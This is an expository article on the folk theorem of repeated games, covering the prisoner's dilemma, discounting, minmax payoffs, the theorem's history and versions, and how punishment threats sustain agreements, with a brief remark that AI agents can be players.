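# The Folk Theorem of Repeated Games and Cooperation Between AI Agents

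## Repeated games, equilibrium and the origin of the theorem

The folk theorem is a family of results in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose. It concerns players who face the same situation repeatedly and can react to what happened earlier. Roughly, if the players care enough about the future and can see what the others have done, they can sustain almost any pattern of average results without a court or a binding contract, provided each player gets more than the others could limit them to. These patterns include cooperation, but also results that favor some players over others and results that are bad for everyone. In *Aumann and Game Theory*, the mathematician Sylvain Sorin (2023) distinguishes between enabling cooperation, which the theorem shows repetition can do, and enforcing it.

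The players need not be people. Economists apply the theory to cartels and to farmers who share a pasture. In his Nobel lecture, *War and Peace*, Robert Aumann (2005) applied it to the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. He added that nobody has to do the calculations consciously, since the evolution of genes or customs can lead to the same equilibria. AI agents, meaning software that pursues a goal through a series of its own actions, can be players too. Whether they meet the theorem's other assumptions is a harder question.

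### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard example, the prisoner's dilemma, is named after a story about two suspects who can each stay silent or blame the other. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and no outside authority can hold them to a promise. The payoffs below come from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the background paper for the economics prize the two men shared. The row player's payoff is listed first in each cell.

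| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gives the row player one unit more whatever the column player does, so game theorists say that defection *dominates* cooperation. The column player faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Talking beforehand does not help, because each player would still get more by breaking a promise to cooperate.

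The payoffs in the table are supposed to measure everything a player cares about, including the other player's welfare. If the entries were only sums of money, a rational player might well cooperate out of concern for the other's income, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes. If decent people would cooperate for such reasons, the table has the wrong numbers for them, and correcting the numbers would give a different game.

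### Strategies and equilibrium

Now suppose the same two players meet again tomorrow and the day after. The game they play in each round is the *stage game*, and the whole sequence of rounds is the *repeated game*. We assume for now that after every round each player sees what the other did.

In a single round, a strategy is just a move, but in the repeated game it is a plan for every possible history, meaning the full list of what both players have done so far. Abraham Neyman, in *Aumann Awarded Nobel Prize*, describes it as a function that takes the history up to a given stage and returns a move for that stage. "Always defect" is a strategy that ignores the history. *Grim trigger* uses the history by cooperating until anyone defects and defecting forever after. "Anyone" includes the player following the strategy, so a player who defects, whether by mistake or out of greed, is then supposed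 to keep defecting. The idea of a credible threat depends on specifying what players would do even after breaking their own plans.

The number of strategies in a repeated game grows very quickly with the number of rounds. Five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma already give each player more than two billion, according to a figure that Eric Rasmusen (2005) takes from earlier work in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*. This matches a count of strategies that depend only on the other player's past moves. Over five rounds, a player may face 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 different records of those moves, with two choices at each, which makes 2³¹ strategies. If a strategy can also depend on the player's own past moves, there are 341 records, and the number of strategies has 103 digits. Theorists therefore prove results about repeated games by proposing a few simple strategies and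 showing that no other strategy, however complex, would earn a player more, instead of checking strategies one at a time.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The one-round dilemma has exactly one, in which both players defect. Defecting in every round is still an equilibrium of the repeated game, because each time a player cooperates with someone who always defects, they lower their own payoff by 1 and gain nothing later. But if the relationship is long enough, there may be other equilibria.

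A Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that nobody would want to carry out. Aumann gives an example with two players, Rowena and Colin. In each round Rowena chooses between an even split, which gives each player 10, and a greedy split, which gives her 100 and Colin 1. At the same time, Colin chooses to accept or punish, and if he punishes, both get nothing. In a single round, Rowena splits greedily and Colin accepts. In the repeated game, Colin can plan to accept as long as Rowena splits evenly and to punish forever once she does not. If Rowena is patient enough, her best reply is to split evenly in every round. Colin then never has to punish, and because neither player gains by switching plans, the two plans form a Nash equilibrium.

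But if Rowena splits greedily anyway, Colin's plan commits him to getting nothing forever, when he could get at least 1 a round by accepting. Following through is not in his interest, and Rowena may well foresee that. Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter concept in 1965 to exclude such equilibria. A *subgame perfect equilibrium* is a set of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including histories that would not occur if everyone followed the plan. Colin's plan fails this test after a greedy split. The even split may still be achievable, but Colin needs a better-designed threat.

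### Patience and the average payoff

Repeating the prisoner's dilemma is not enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose both players know that round 20 is the last. Both defect in that round, whatever has happened before, because there are no later rounds to influence. Nothing they do in round 19 can then change round 20, so they defect in round 19 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Rasmusen points out that this result does not depend on subgame perfection, since every Nash equilibrium of the repeated dilemma with a fixed last round leads to defection throughout. The classical folk theorem therefore deals with games that have no known last round.

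In a game that never ends, a player who gets 2 in every round and a player who gets 1 in every round both have infinite total payoffs, so comparing totals does not show who did better. The usual remedy is a *discount factor*, written δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round relative to the current one. A payoff one round ahead is multiplied by δ, a payoff two rounds ahead by δ², and so on.

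One can read δ as patience. A player with δ = 0.9 values 1 unit in the next round at 0.9 now. Aumann stresses that he means the player's subjective rate, not just what a bank pays. In his example, cooperation becomes possible at exactly δ = 0.9. Rowena gains 90 by splitting greedily once, but if Colin then punishes her forever, she loses 10 in every later round. At δ = 0.9, those losses add up to 10 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 90. If she is any less patient, they add up to less than 90, and even permanent punishment doesn't deter her.

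δ can also be the probability that there will be another round. If the game continues after each round with probability δ, the players reach a round t steps ahead with probability δ to the power t, and the expected total is the same sum as before. Both readings can apply together. A player who values the next round at 0.95 of this one, in a relationship that survives each round with probability 0.9, acts as if δ were 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. However, the game can't have a known deadline. Rasmusen contrasts a game that will stop at some uncertain date before a fixed deadline with one that has a constant chance of stopping. As the deadline approaches, the maximum number of remaining rounds falls to zero, as in the finite case. With a constant chance of stopping, the expected number of remaining rounds is the same after a thousand rounds as at the beginning.

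To compare a stream of payoffs with the numbers in the table, theorists multiply the discounted sum by 1 − δ:

$$\text{average payoff} = (1-\delta)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\delta^{t}u_t$$

Here u_t is the player's payoff in round t, counting from 0. The weights 1, δ, δ², … add up to 1/(1 − δ), so the factor 1 − δ in front makes them add up to 1, and a player who gets 2 in every round has an average payoff of 2 whatever δ is. Suppose instead that the players take turns defecting while the other cooperates, so that one gets 3, 0, 3, 0, … and the other gets 0, 3, 0, 3, …. The player who defects first averages 3/(1 + δ) and the other averages 3δ/(1 + δ). At δ = 0.9 these averages are about 1.58 and 1.42. As δ approaches 1, the advantage of defecting first disappears and both averages approach 1.5.

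The same formula clarifies the role of "patient enough" in the theorem. At δ = 0.9 the first ten rounds carry about 65 per cent of the total weight, and at δ = 0.99 less than 10 per cent. For very patient players, a short episode, whether a profitable betrayal or a spell of punishment, matters little compared with the pattern that play settles into.

### Where the theorem came from

The idea that repetition can support cooperation is nearly as old as game theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded in 1944 with *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. In a passage from the 1953 edition, reproduced by the economics blogger Robert Vienneau, they wrote that if one applied their theory to a long series of plays, one would see "agreements and all forms of cooperation as establishing themselves by repetition". The mechanism they gave was a player's wish to maintain a good record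 and to be able to rely on the partner's record. Vienneau takes this as a rough statement of the folk theorem. That reading is generous, because von Neumann and Morgenstern did not work out which agreements repetition could support, and they preferred to apply their theory to a single play.

Others came closer to the theorem during the 1950s. Thomas Schelling argued in 1956 that many agreements hold only because cheating would destroy later opportunities worth more than the momentary gain. He suggested that people facing one large bargain could create such opportunities by dividing it into consecutive parts. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences judged that game theory was not yet developed enough for him to state these conjectures precisely, let alone prove them. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa discussed the repeated prisoner's dilemma in their 1957 textbook *Games and Decisions* but did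 not have the theorem. Martin Shubik published a special case in 1959, with a proof that contained the beginnings of the general proof.

In his 1959 paper, Aumann determined which outcomes of a repeated game survive when groups of players can deviate together, as well as individually. This is a harder problem than the folk theorem, which considers only individual deviations. To solve it, he had to define infinitely repeated games precisely, including their strategies and payoffs, and Sorin credits him with the first formal definition. The work also produced a simpler and more useful result as a by-product. Neyman observes that applying Aumann's method to deviations by one player at a time gives essentially the folk theorem.

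Aumann told his colleague Sergiu Hart (2006), in *An interview with Robert Aumann*, that he knew the folk theorem in the late 1950s but was too young to recognise its importance and wanted something deeper. Mathematicians of the time published only a small part of what they knew, and a result with an easy proof hardly seemed worth a paper. He thought other people quite possibly knew it too, since anyone who thinks a little about repeated games soon arrives at it. When he surveyed the field in the 1970s, he called it the folk theorem "because its authorship is not clear", as with folk songs.

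The theorem is called "folk" because it has no known author, not because it is unproven. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, prove the basic version in one short paragraph.

That basic version covered only Nash equilibria, which may rest on threats like Colin's. In the form that descends from Aumann's paper, it also measured payoffs by their long-run average, as if players did not mind waiting. In 1971 James Friedman allowed for impatience and showed that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than they would get in some Nash equilibrium of the stage game. This includes mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but in many other games it leaves out some outcomes that the folk theorem allows. Friedman claimed only a Nash equilibrium, though Fudenberg and Maskin note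 that his strategies are also subgame perfect. In 1976 Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and independently Ariel Rubinstein, proved that credible threats can support the full range of outcomes, but only for players who do not discount the future. Their papers did not appear in print until 1994.

It was not obvious that the theorem could hold with both discounting and credible threats. Punishing someone can also hurt the punisher, and when players discount the future, this can make a threat empty that a perfectly patient player would carry out. In 1986, Fudenberg and Maskin showed that with two players, the theorem's full range of payoffs is still possible under both requirements. With three or more players, they needed an extra condition on the payoffs, and they constructed an example, of a kind they call "quite degenerate", in which the result fails without it.

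## Which average payoffs repetition can sustain

In any equilibrium of a repeated game, the players cannot average more than the stage game makes possible, and no player will accept an average payoff below what they could guarantee themselves. According to the folk theorem, there are almost no other limits on average payoffs if the players are patient.

### Feasible payoffs

Each combination of actions in the stage game gives a list of payoffs, one per player. In the standard prisoner's dilemma the four lists are (2, 2), (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Players who repeat one combination forever average exactly its payoffs. If they move between combinations, they average something in between, depending on how much weight each combination gets. The *feasible payoffs* are all the averages that some choice of weights can produce:

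$$F=\Big\{\sum_{a} w_a\,u(a)\;:\; w_a\ge 0,\ \sum_a w_a=1\Big\}$$

Here a is a combination of actions, u(a) is its list of payoffs and w_a is its weight. This set is called the *convex hull* of the points u(a). With two players, one can draw it by plotting the points and stretching a rubber band around them.

Players cannot always reach a feasible payoff in a single round. Ali (2011), in *Notes for Economics 200c*, gives the example of Ann and Bob, who have broken up and each choose between a Led Zeppelin concert and a Rush concert. If they meet, both get 0. Otherwise, whoever sees Led Zeppelin gets 3 and the other gets 1. The payoff (2, 2) is halfway between (3, 1) and (1, 3), but if each privately tosses a coin, they will sometimes meet. In a repeated game they can take turns seeing Led Zeppelin, which brings both averages close to 2 if they are patient. They can also use one public coin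 toss to decide who goes where, which gives each an expected payoff of exactly 2.

Many proofs assume a public coin because it keeps the strategies simple. Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, note that this assumption is not restrictive in infinitely repeated games, because a suitable sequence of actions can replace the coin.

### The minmax payoff

A player's *minmax payoff* is the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold them if they respond as well as possible. For player i it is

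$$\underline{v}_i=\min_{a_{-i}}\ \max_{a_i}\ u_i(a_i,a_{-i})$$

where a_i is player i's action and a_{−i} stands for the actions of everyone else. The formula works from the inside out. For each thing the others might do, find player i's best reply and what it pays. Then find the choice by the others that makes this best reply pay least.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the row player's best reply gives a payoff of 3 if the column player cooperates and 1 if the column player defects. The row player's minmax payoff is the smaller of these, 1, and the column player's is the same. In Aumann's game, Colin can hold Rowena to 0 by punishing, whatever she does. Rowena can hold Colin to 1 but no lower, because he can always accept the greedy split.

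A payoff is *individually rational* for a player if it is at least their minmax payoff, and strictly so if it is higher.

### The theorem in both directions

No Nash equilibrium gives a player less than their minmax payoff, however patient the players are. Osborne (2018), in *ECO2030*, gives a short proof. Whatever strategies the others use, player i can work out after every history what they are about to do and choose the best reply for that round alone. This gives player i at least the minmax payoff in every round, even if the others retaliate, so the average is at least that much. If a set of strategies gave player i less, player i would gain by switching to this strategy, so the set would not be an equilibrium.

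The averages cannot lie outside the feasible set either, because they are weighted averages of stage-game payoffs.

This second argument requires all players to have the same discount factor. If Ann and Bob differ in patience, they can gain by trading over time, as one of Ali's exercises suggests. Suppose Ann's δ is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.5, and Bob sees Led Zeppelin in the first two rounds while Ann sees it in every later round. Bob then averages 2.5 and Ann averages 2.62. Their total is 5.12, although no feasible payoffs in their game add up to more than 4. The usual statements of the theorem assume a common δ.

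The converse, which is the harder half of the theorem, covers any feasible payoff v that gives every player i strictly more than their minmax payoff. For each such v, there is a number δ* below 1 such that, for every δ between δ* and 1, the repeated game has a Nash equilibrium in which each player i averages exactly v_i. The players follow a plan that produces v, and if one of them deviates, the others hold that player to their minmax payoff from then on. Because δ* depends on v, some of these payoffs may not be sustainable at a given δ.

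Abreu and colleagues consider it obvious that an equilibrium payoff must be feasible and individually rational, but they find it surprising that these two conditions are also almost sufficient. They are only "almost" sufficient partly because the folk theorem requires each player to average strictly more than their minmax payoff. A player who averages no more than that has little to fear from punishment, and Fudenberg and Maskin mention an example by Forges, Mertens and Neyman that shows why the strict inequality matters.

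### The region for the prisoner's dilemma

In the standard dilemma, the feasible set is a four-sided figure with corners at (1, 1), (3, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 3). The individually rational payoffs are those that give both players at least 1. The two regions overlap in a smaller four-sided figure with corners at (1, 1), (2.5, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2.5), which covers half the area of the feasible set. The corner (2.5, 1) lies on the edge from (2, 2) to (3, 0), where the second player loses two units for each unit the first player gains, so the second player is down to 1 when the first reaches 2.5.

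The theorem covers every point in the overlap that gives both players more than 1, including points on the two upper edges. Here are some arrangements and their long-run averages:

| What the players do | Average payoffs | More than minmax for both? |
|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 2, 2 | Yes |
| They take turns defecting | 1.5, 1.5 | Yes |
| Three rounds of mutual cooperation, then one in which only the first player defects | 2.25, 1.5 | Yes |
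| One round of mutual cooperation, then one in which only the first player defects | 2.5, 1 | No, the second player gets exactly 1 |
| Only the first player ever defects | 3, 0 | No, the second player gets less than 1 |
| Both always defect | 1, 1 | No, but it is an equilibrium anyway |

The arrangement that averages (2.25, 1.5) is unequal but efficient, because no feasible payoff is better for both players. The first player gets (2 + 2 + 2 + 3)/4 and the second gets (2 + 2 + 2 + 0)/4. At δ = 0.9, the discounted averages are about 2.21 and 1.58, because the unequal round comes last in each cycle. The first player's defection in every fourth round is part of the equilibrium plan. If the second player refuses to cooperate in that round, the second player has deviated, and the first player punishes the deviation.

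The order of the rounds also matters, because the plan has to be worth following in every round. Suppose the players keep the same proportions but use larger blocks, with thirty rounds of mutual cooperation followed by ten in which only the first player defects. At δ = 0.9, the second player's average payoff from the start of the ten bad rounds onward is only about 0.68. Defecting forever would give at least 1, so the plan fails. In the four-round cycle, the second player's average from any round onward never falls below about 1.42. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) makes the general point that a sequence can have the right average at the start and still leave players with later payoffs far from the target.

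The size of the region also explains Aumann's unusual use of the word "cooperative". He calls an outcome cooperative if no player can guarantee themselves anything better. In his statement of the folk theorem, the cooperative outcomes of the stage game are the equilibrium outcomes of the repeated game. This definition also covers mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma and the arrangement in which one player regularly exploits the other. The theorem doesn't determine which of these outcomes the players will choose.

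### Versions of the theorem

The versions differ in how players value the future, whether threats must be credible and whether the game ends.

If players care only about their long-run average, a one-time gain is worth nothing to them, and even payoffs exactly at the minmax level are sustainable. Rubinstein (1979), in *Equilibrium in Supergames with the Overtaking Criterion*, saw a drawback in using the average, since it ignores whatever happens in any finite stretch of time. He instead used the overtaking criterion, under which one stream of payoffs is better than another if its running total eventually gets ahead and stays ahead by some margin. A one-time gain then counts, and his theorem for subgame perfect equilibrium requires payoffs strictly above the minmax level.

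Friedman's version of the theorem uses stage-game equilibrium payoffs instead of minmax payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma both are (1, 1), so it covers the same region as the full theorem. In the game between Rowena and Colin, the full theorem covers the even split, but Friedman's version covers nothing because no feasible payoff gives Rowena more than the 100 she gets in the stage-game equilibrium.

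Threatening each player with the stage-game equilibrium that is worst for that player can sustain more payoffs than Friedman's version. *Refundable Deposits* uses this wider set. Ann and Bob's game has two equilibria without randomisation, which pay (3, 1) and (1, 3), and no feasible payoff is better for both players than either of these. But if Ann expects (1, 3) after she deviates and Bob expects (3, 1) after he does, patient players can sustain any feasible payoff that gives each of them more than 1.

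With three or more players, credible threats may not be enough to push payoffs down to the minmax level. In Fudenberg and Maskin's counterexample, three players each choose one of two options, and all of them get 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different options, but no subgame perfect equilibrium gives anyone an average below 1/4. However the players randomise, at least one of them faces two others who each choose the same option with probability 1/2 or more. By choosing that option too, this player gets at least 1/4 in the current round. If m is the lowest average that any subgame perfect equilibrium allows, the player can therefore secure at least (1 − δ)/4 + δm. So m must be at least (1 − δ)/4 + δm, which means that m is at least 1/4.

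Because the three players have identical interests, they cannot punish one without punishing all. Abreu and colleagues showed that the theorem holds as long as no two players have *equivalent* payoffs, meaning payoffs that become identical after a change of zero point and scale. For games where some players do have equivalent payoffs, *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) uses a higher floor, Wen's "effective minmax". This is the lowest payoff to which a player can be held when anyone who shares that player's interests may also respond.

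Players can sometimes sustain cooperation even when they know which round is the last. Ali describes a game, played three times without discounting, in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and betraying a cooperator gives 4. Unlike the prisoner's dilemma, the stage game has two equilibria, one that gives each player 0 and one that gives each player x. The players can plan to cooperate in the first round and then play the better equilibrium twice, or the worse one twice if someone has betrayed the other. A player who betrays gains 1 in the first round and loses 2x over the next two, so the plan works if x is at least 1/2. In 1985, Benoît and Krishna proved a folk theorem for long, finitely repeated games in which every player has two different equilibrium payoffs in the stage game.

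| Version | Rounds and how players value them | Equilibrium | Extra assumptions | Payoffs sustained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical theorem | Infinite, long-run average | Nash | None | All feasible payoffs at or above minmax |
| Aumann and Shapley; Rubinstein's earlier work | Infinite, long-run average | Subgame perfect | None | The same |
| Rubinstein | Infinite, running totals | Subgame perfect | Players repeat one outcome or a fixed cycle | Averages strictly above minmax |
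| Discounted classical theorem | Infinite, δ near 1 | Nash | None | All feasible payoffs strictly above minmax |
| Friedman | Infinite, δ near 1 | Subgame perfect | None | All feasible payoffs strictly above those of a stage-game equilibrium |
| Fudenberg and Maskin | Infinite, δ near 1 | Subgame perfect | Two players | All feasible payoffs strictly above minmax |
| Abreu and colleagues | Infinite, δ near 1 | Subgame perfect | No two players have equivalent payoffs | All feasible payoffs strictly above minmax |
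| Benoît and Krishna | Finite but long, δ near 1 | Subgame perfect | Each player has two stage-game equilibrium payoffs; no two players have equivalent payoffs | Approximately all feasible payoffs above minmax |

Even the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma has a folk theorem if the players are slightly unsure about each other. Fudenberg and Maskin assume a small probability that a player is "crazy" and will carry out punishments that a rational player would not. In their proof, the kind of craziness depends on the payoff to be sustained. Benoît and Krishna showed that every such payoff can be sustained with the same kind of crazy player, one who doesn't care about any outcome and who might appear only towards the end of the game.

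Benoît and Krishna also argue that the distinction between finite and infinite games matters less than it seems, and that the theorem needs a severe enough threat late in the game. In one of their examples, mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 0 and betraying a cooperator pays x. The game has no last round, but the chance of another round falls gradually towards one half. Late in the game, continued cooperation is worth about 2 + 1 + 0.5 + …, or 4. If x is 5, betrayal is worth more than that, so cooperation unravels from the distant future back to the present and only mutual defection remains, however slowly the chance falls. If x is 4 and the chance falls slowly enough, the players can sustain every feasible, individually rational payoff.

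### How low the floor can be

A player's minmax payoff depends on what the others could do to that player, regardless of how doing it would affect their own payoffs. Rowena's is 0 even though Colin hurts himself by punishing her. They can sustain an average of 2 each, with Rowena always splitting evenly and Colin accepting in only one round out of five. Both would do much better if Colin accepted every time. Still, Rowena's average in an equilibrium cannot fall to 0, because any feasible payoff that gives her less than 1 also gives Colin less than 1, which is his minmax payoff.

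The floor also depends on whether the punishers can randomise. Xu (2025), in *ECON 6110, Microeconomic Theory III Section 8*, uses a game in which the row player has three actions and the column player has two. The row player's payoffs are:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | −2 | 1 |
| **Middle** | 1 | −2 |
| **Down** | 0 | 0 |

If the column player must pick one action, the row player can always reply with the action that gives 1, so the *pure* minmax payoff is 1. But if the column player chooses left or right with equal probability, Up and Middle both give −0.5 on average, and the best reply is Down, which gives 0, so the *mixed* minmax payoff is 0. Randomising makes the punishment harsher because the row player can't tell which action to respond to.

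A punisher will randomise only between actions that are equally attractive. Abreu and colleagues make them so by adjusting the punisher's later rewards according to the action chosen, and the size of these adjustments depends on the discount factor δ. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) requires strategies to remain an equilibrium over a range of discount factors, and the folk theorem then holds relative to a modified minmax payoff.

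Two or more punishers can hold a player to an even lower payoff by coordinating secretly. Suppose three players each choose left or right, and one of them, the target, gets 0 if all three choose the same side and 1 otherwise. If the other two choose without randomizing, the target can always get 1. If they toss separate coins, the target averages 3/4. If they share one coin toss that the target can't see, they always choose the same side, and the target averages only 1/2. Fudenberg and Maskin follow the usual practice of excluding such coordination. If real players can use it, the usual minmax payoff overstates what a player can count on.

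The ability to do harm can lower the floor even if no one would use it in a single round. One of Ali's exercises contains the standard prisoner's dilemma plus a third action, which one might call "harm":

| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | −2, 0 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | −2, 0 |
| **Row harms** | 0, −2 | 0, −2 | −4, −4 |

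Harming gives a lower payoff than defecting, whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is still the only equilibrium of a single round. But the option to harm lowers each player's minmax payoff from 1 to −2, and the area of the sustainable region grows from 1.5 to 16. The region now includes (3, 0), in which one player defects forever while the other keeps cooperating for fear of something worse. It also includes (−1, −1), which leaves both players worse off than if they had always defected. Since there are only two players, Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem applies, and sufficiently patient players can sustain both outcomes with credible threats.

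## How threats of punishment hold an agreement together

A player who is tempted to break an agreement has to compare a gain now with losses later. Suppose that breaking it gains g in the current round and costs l in every later round. Discounted to the present, the losses add up to l(δ + δ² + …), or lδ/(1 − δ). The player keeps to the agreement if this is at least g:

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,l\;\ge\; g\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \delta\;\ge\;\frac{g}{g+l}$$

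In the standard prisoner's dilemma under grim trigger, a defector gets 3 instead of 2 once, then 1 instead of 2 in every later round. Both g and l are therefore 1, and cooperation holds when δ is at least 1/2. *Repeated Games*, a course handout from the London School of Economics, derives the same threshold from the same payoffs. In Aumann's game, Rowena's g is 90 and her l is 10, which again gives a threshold of 0.9.

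The required δ depends only on the ratio of g to l, so doubling every payoff leaves it unchanged. If the payoff for betraying a cooperator were 11 instead of 3, g would be 9 and the required δ would be 0.9.

Shorter rounds also help sustain cooperation. Benoît and Krishna consider players who have a fixed annual discount factor but can revise their moves several times a year. Suppose a player values next year's payoffs at 0.3 times this year's. With one round a year, this player would defect. With two rounds a year, the gain from defecting and the loss from punishment shrink by the same proportion in each round, while the discount factor per round rises to the square root of 0.3, about 0.55, which is high enough for the player to cooperate. This assumes that each player sees the other's last move before making the next one.

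Punishment need not last forever. If the players defect for k rounds after a betrayal and then return to cooperation, the betrayer loses l(δ + … + δᵏ). In the standard dilemma, one round of punishment is never enough, because the betrayer loses only δ, which is less than the 1 gained. Two rounds are enough if δ is at least 0.62, and three if it is at least 0.54. Shorter punishments therefore require more patient players, but the players lose less if someone defects by mistake.

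### Unequal agreements

When the agreed actions change from round to round, every player must have a reason to continue in every round. The lecture slides *Infinitely Repeated Games* give the test for plans backed by grim trigger. In each round, the best payoff a player could get by deviating in that round, plus the discounted value of the stage-game equilibrium in all later rounds, must not exceed the value of continuing with the plan.

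Consider the arrangement with three rounds of mutual cooperation followed by one in which only the first player defects. The second player gets 2, 2, 2, 0 and then the same again. The second player could gain 1 by defecting in any of these rounds, but the patience needed to resist differs:

| Round of the cycle | Payoff from complying now | Payoff from defecting now | δ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
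| First cooperative round | 2 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Second cooperative round | 2 | 3 | 0.69 |
| Third cooperative round | 2 | 3 | 0.77 |
| Round in which only the first player defects | 0 | 1 | 0.54 |

The second player has a stronger incentive to defect in the round before the bad one than in the bad round itself, when defecting would forfeit the three good rounds that come next. Defecting a round earlier gains the player 1 immediately and another 1 in the following round, because mutual defection pays 1 where the plan would have paid 0. The losses begin only two rounds after the defection. The player has no incentive to defect in this earlier round if 2δ⁴ + δ³ + δ² − δ − 1 ≥ 0, which holds from δ ≈ 0.773 upwards.

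The first player, who benefits from the inequality, would comply at a δ slightly below 1/2. So at δ = 0.7, grim trigger can support equal cooperation but not this unequal version. If the bad round came after every two cooperative rounds instead of every three, δ would have to be about 0.83.

### Checking one deviation at a time

These calculations cover only a player who defects once and then goes along with the punishment. A player could also try a more elaborate plan, such as defecting, cooperating for a while and defecting again, but the *one-shot deviation principle* makes it unnecessary to check such plans. By this principle, a set of strategies is a subgame perfect equilibrium if and only if no player can gain, after any history of play, by departing from their strategy for one round and then returning to it.

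LSE proves this in two steps. First, if an elaborate deviation gains some amount G, discounting makes everything after some distant date worth less than G/2, so the player can drop all departures after that date and still gain. Second, only a finite number of departures remain, so they can be checked one at a time, starting with the last. If the last departure is profitable from that point on, it is a profitable one-shot deviation. If not, the player loses nothing by dropping it, and the same check applies to the one before. Since the whole series is profitable, this process must eventually reach a single departure that is profitable by itself.

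Discounting matters in the first step. In LSE's counterexample, one person chooses a or b in every round, forever, and gets a payoff of 1 if they choose a infinitely often and 0 otherwise. Someone who always chooses b gains nothing by switching to a in one round, or even in a million rounds, but would get 1 by always choosing a.

The principle also requires checking what players would do after someone has broken the plan. Osborne uses this to show why grim trigger must respond to a player's own defections. Suppose instead that each player reacts only to the other's. If the column player defects while the row player cooperates, the row player is supposed to defect forever from the next round. The column player, having seen no defection by the row player, cooperates once more. In the standard dilemma, the row player then gets 3 followed by 1 in every later round, an average of 3 − 2δ. Overlooking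 the defection would give 2 in every round, which is better whenever δ is above 1/2. So the threat to punish fails for almost every δ at which it could have supported cooperation. Under the usual version, both players defect after any defection, and neither gains by doing otherwise.

*Tit for tat*, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, has a similar weakness. If two players use it and one defects once, they then take turns defecting. The first defector gets 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on, for an average of 3/(1 + δ). In the standard dilemma, this is no better than steady cooperation if δ is at least 1/2. But a victim who retaliates, as tit for tat requires, gets the same sequence from that point on, and prefers it to forgiving only if δ is at most 1/2. Tit for tat is therefore a Nash equilibrium for every δ from 1/2 up, but it is subgame perfect only when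 δ is exactly 1/2. With the slightly different payoffs in one of Ali's exercises, it is never subgame perfect.

### Falling back on a stage-game equilibrium

*A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) extended the idea behind grim trigger to other games. An equilibrium of the stage game gives each player i a payoff of e_i, and the players agree on an outcome that gives each of them a higher payoff, v_i. They follow the agreement until someone deviates, and then play the stage-game equilibrium forever.

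By the one-shot deviation principle, two checks are enough. After a deviation, each player's action is already the best reply to the others' actions in that round, and nothing anyone does will change later rounds, so nobody gains by departing from the punishment. Before a deviation, let d_i be the most that player i could get in one round by breaking the agreement. Player i complies if

$$(1-\delta)\,d_i+\delta\,e_i\;\le\; v_i$$

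As δ approaches 1, the left side approaches e_i, which is less than v_i, so the condition holds for every sufficiently patient player. Solving for δ again gives δ ≥ g/(g + l), with g = d_i − v_i and l = v_i − e_i. The agreement holds only if δ is at least as large as the highest such ratio among the players.

If the players use a public coin to produce v, the condition is a little stricter. As Ali notes, a player may have to accept less than v_i in the current round because of the toss, and complying must still be worthwhile.

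The punishment in Friedman's proof is self-enforcing because it is an equilibrium of the stage game, but requiring an equilibrium also limits how severe the punishment can be. To sustain the even split between Rowena and Colin, for example, the players need a harsher punishment that also hurts the punisher.

### Making a costly punishment credible

If punishing is costly, one can threaten to punish anyone who fails to punish, and then anyone who fails to carry out that second punishment. Aumann and Shapley, and Rubinstein, built their proofs for players who do not discount the future on such a sequence. Fudenberg and Maskin show why it can fail with discounting, using a game with these payoffs:

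| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| **Row plays D** | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |

A player can hold the other to 0 by playing D, but gets −2 while doing so. Suppose the players want to sustain an average of 0.5 each by following a public coin that tells both to play C three quarters of the time and D otherwise. When the coin says D, a player can gain 1 by playing C. Without discounting, two rounds at 0 instead of 0.5 would cancel that gain. The punisher loses 2.5 in each of those rounds, so the punishment threatened for failing to carry them out has to last 11 rounds. Whoever carries out that longer punishment also loses 2.5 per round, so the next one has to last 56 rounds. With discounting, even endless punishment takes away at most 0.5δ/(1 − δ), so for any δ below 1 the sequence eventually requires a punishment more severe than any available.

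In Fudenberg and Maskin's solution for two players, both punish each other at the same time. After either player deviates, each holds the other to the minmax payoff for a fixed number of rounds, and then they return to the agreement. If either deviates during the punishment, it starts over. That player can get no more than the minmax payoff in that round and has to wait longer for the agreement to resume.

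In their example, one round of punishment in which both play D is enough to deter deviations. A player who breaks the agreement gains 1 now and loses 1.5 in the next round. A player who refuses to take part in the punishment also gains 1 now and loses 1.5 in the next round, when the players have to repeat it. Both deviations are unprofitable if δ is at least 2/3.

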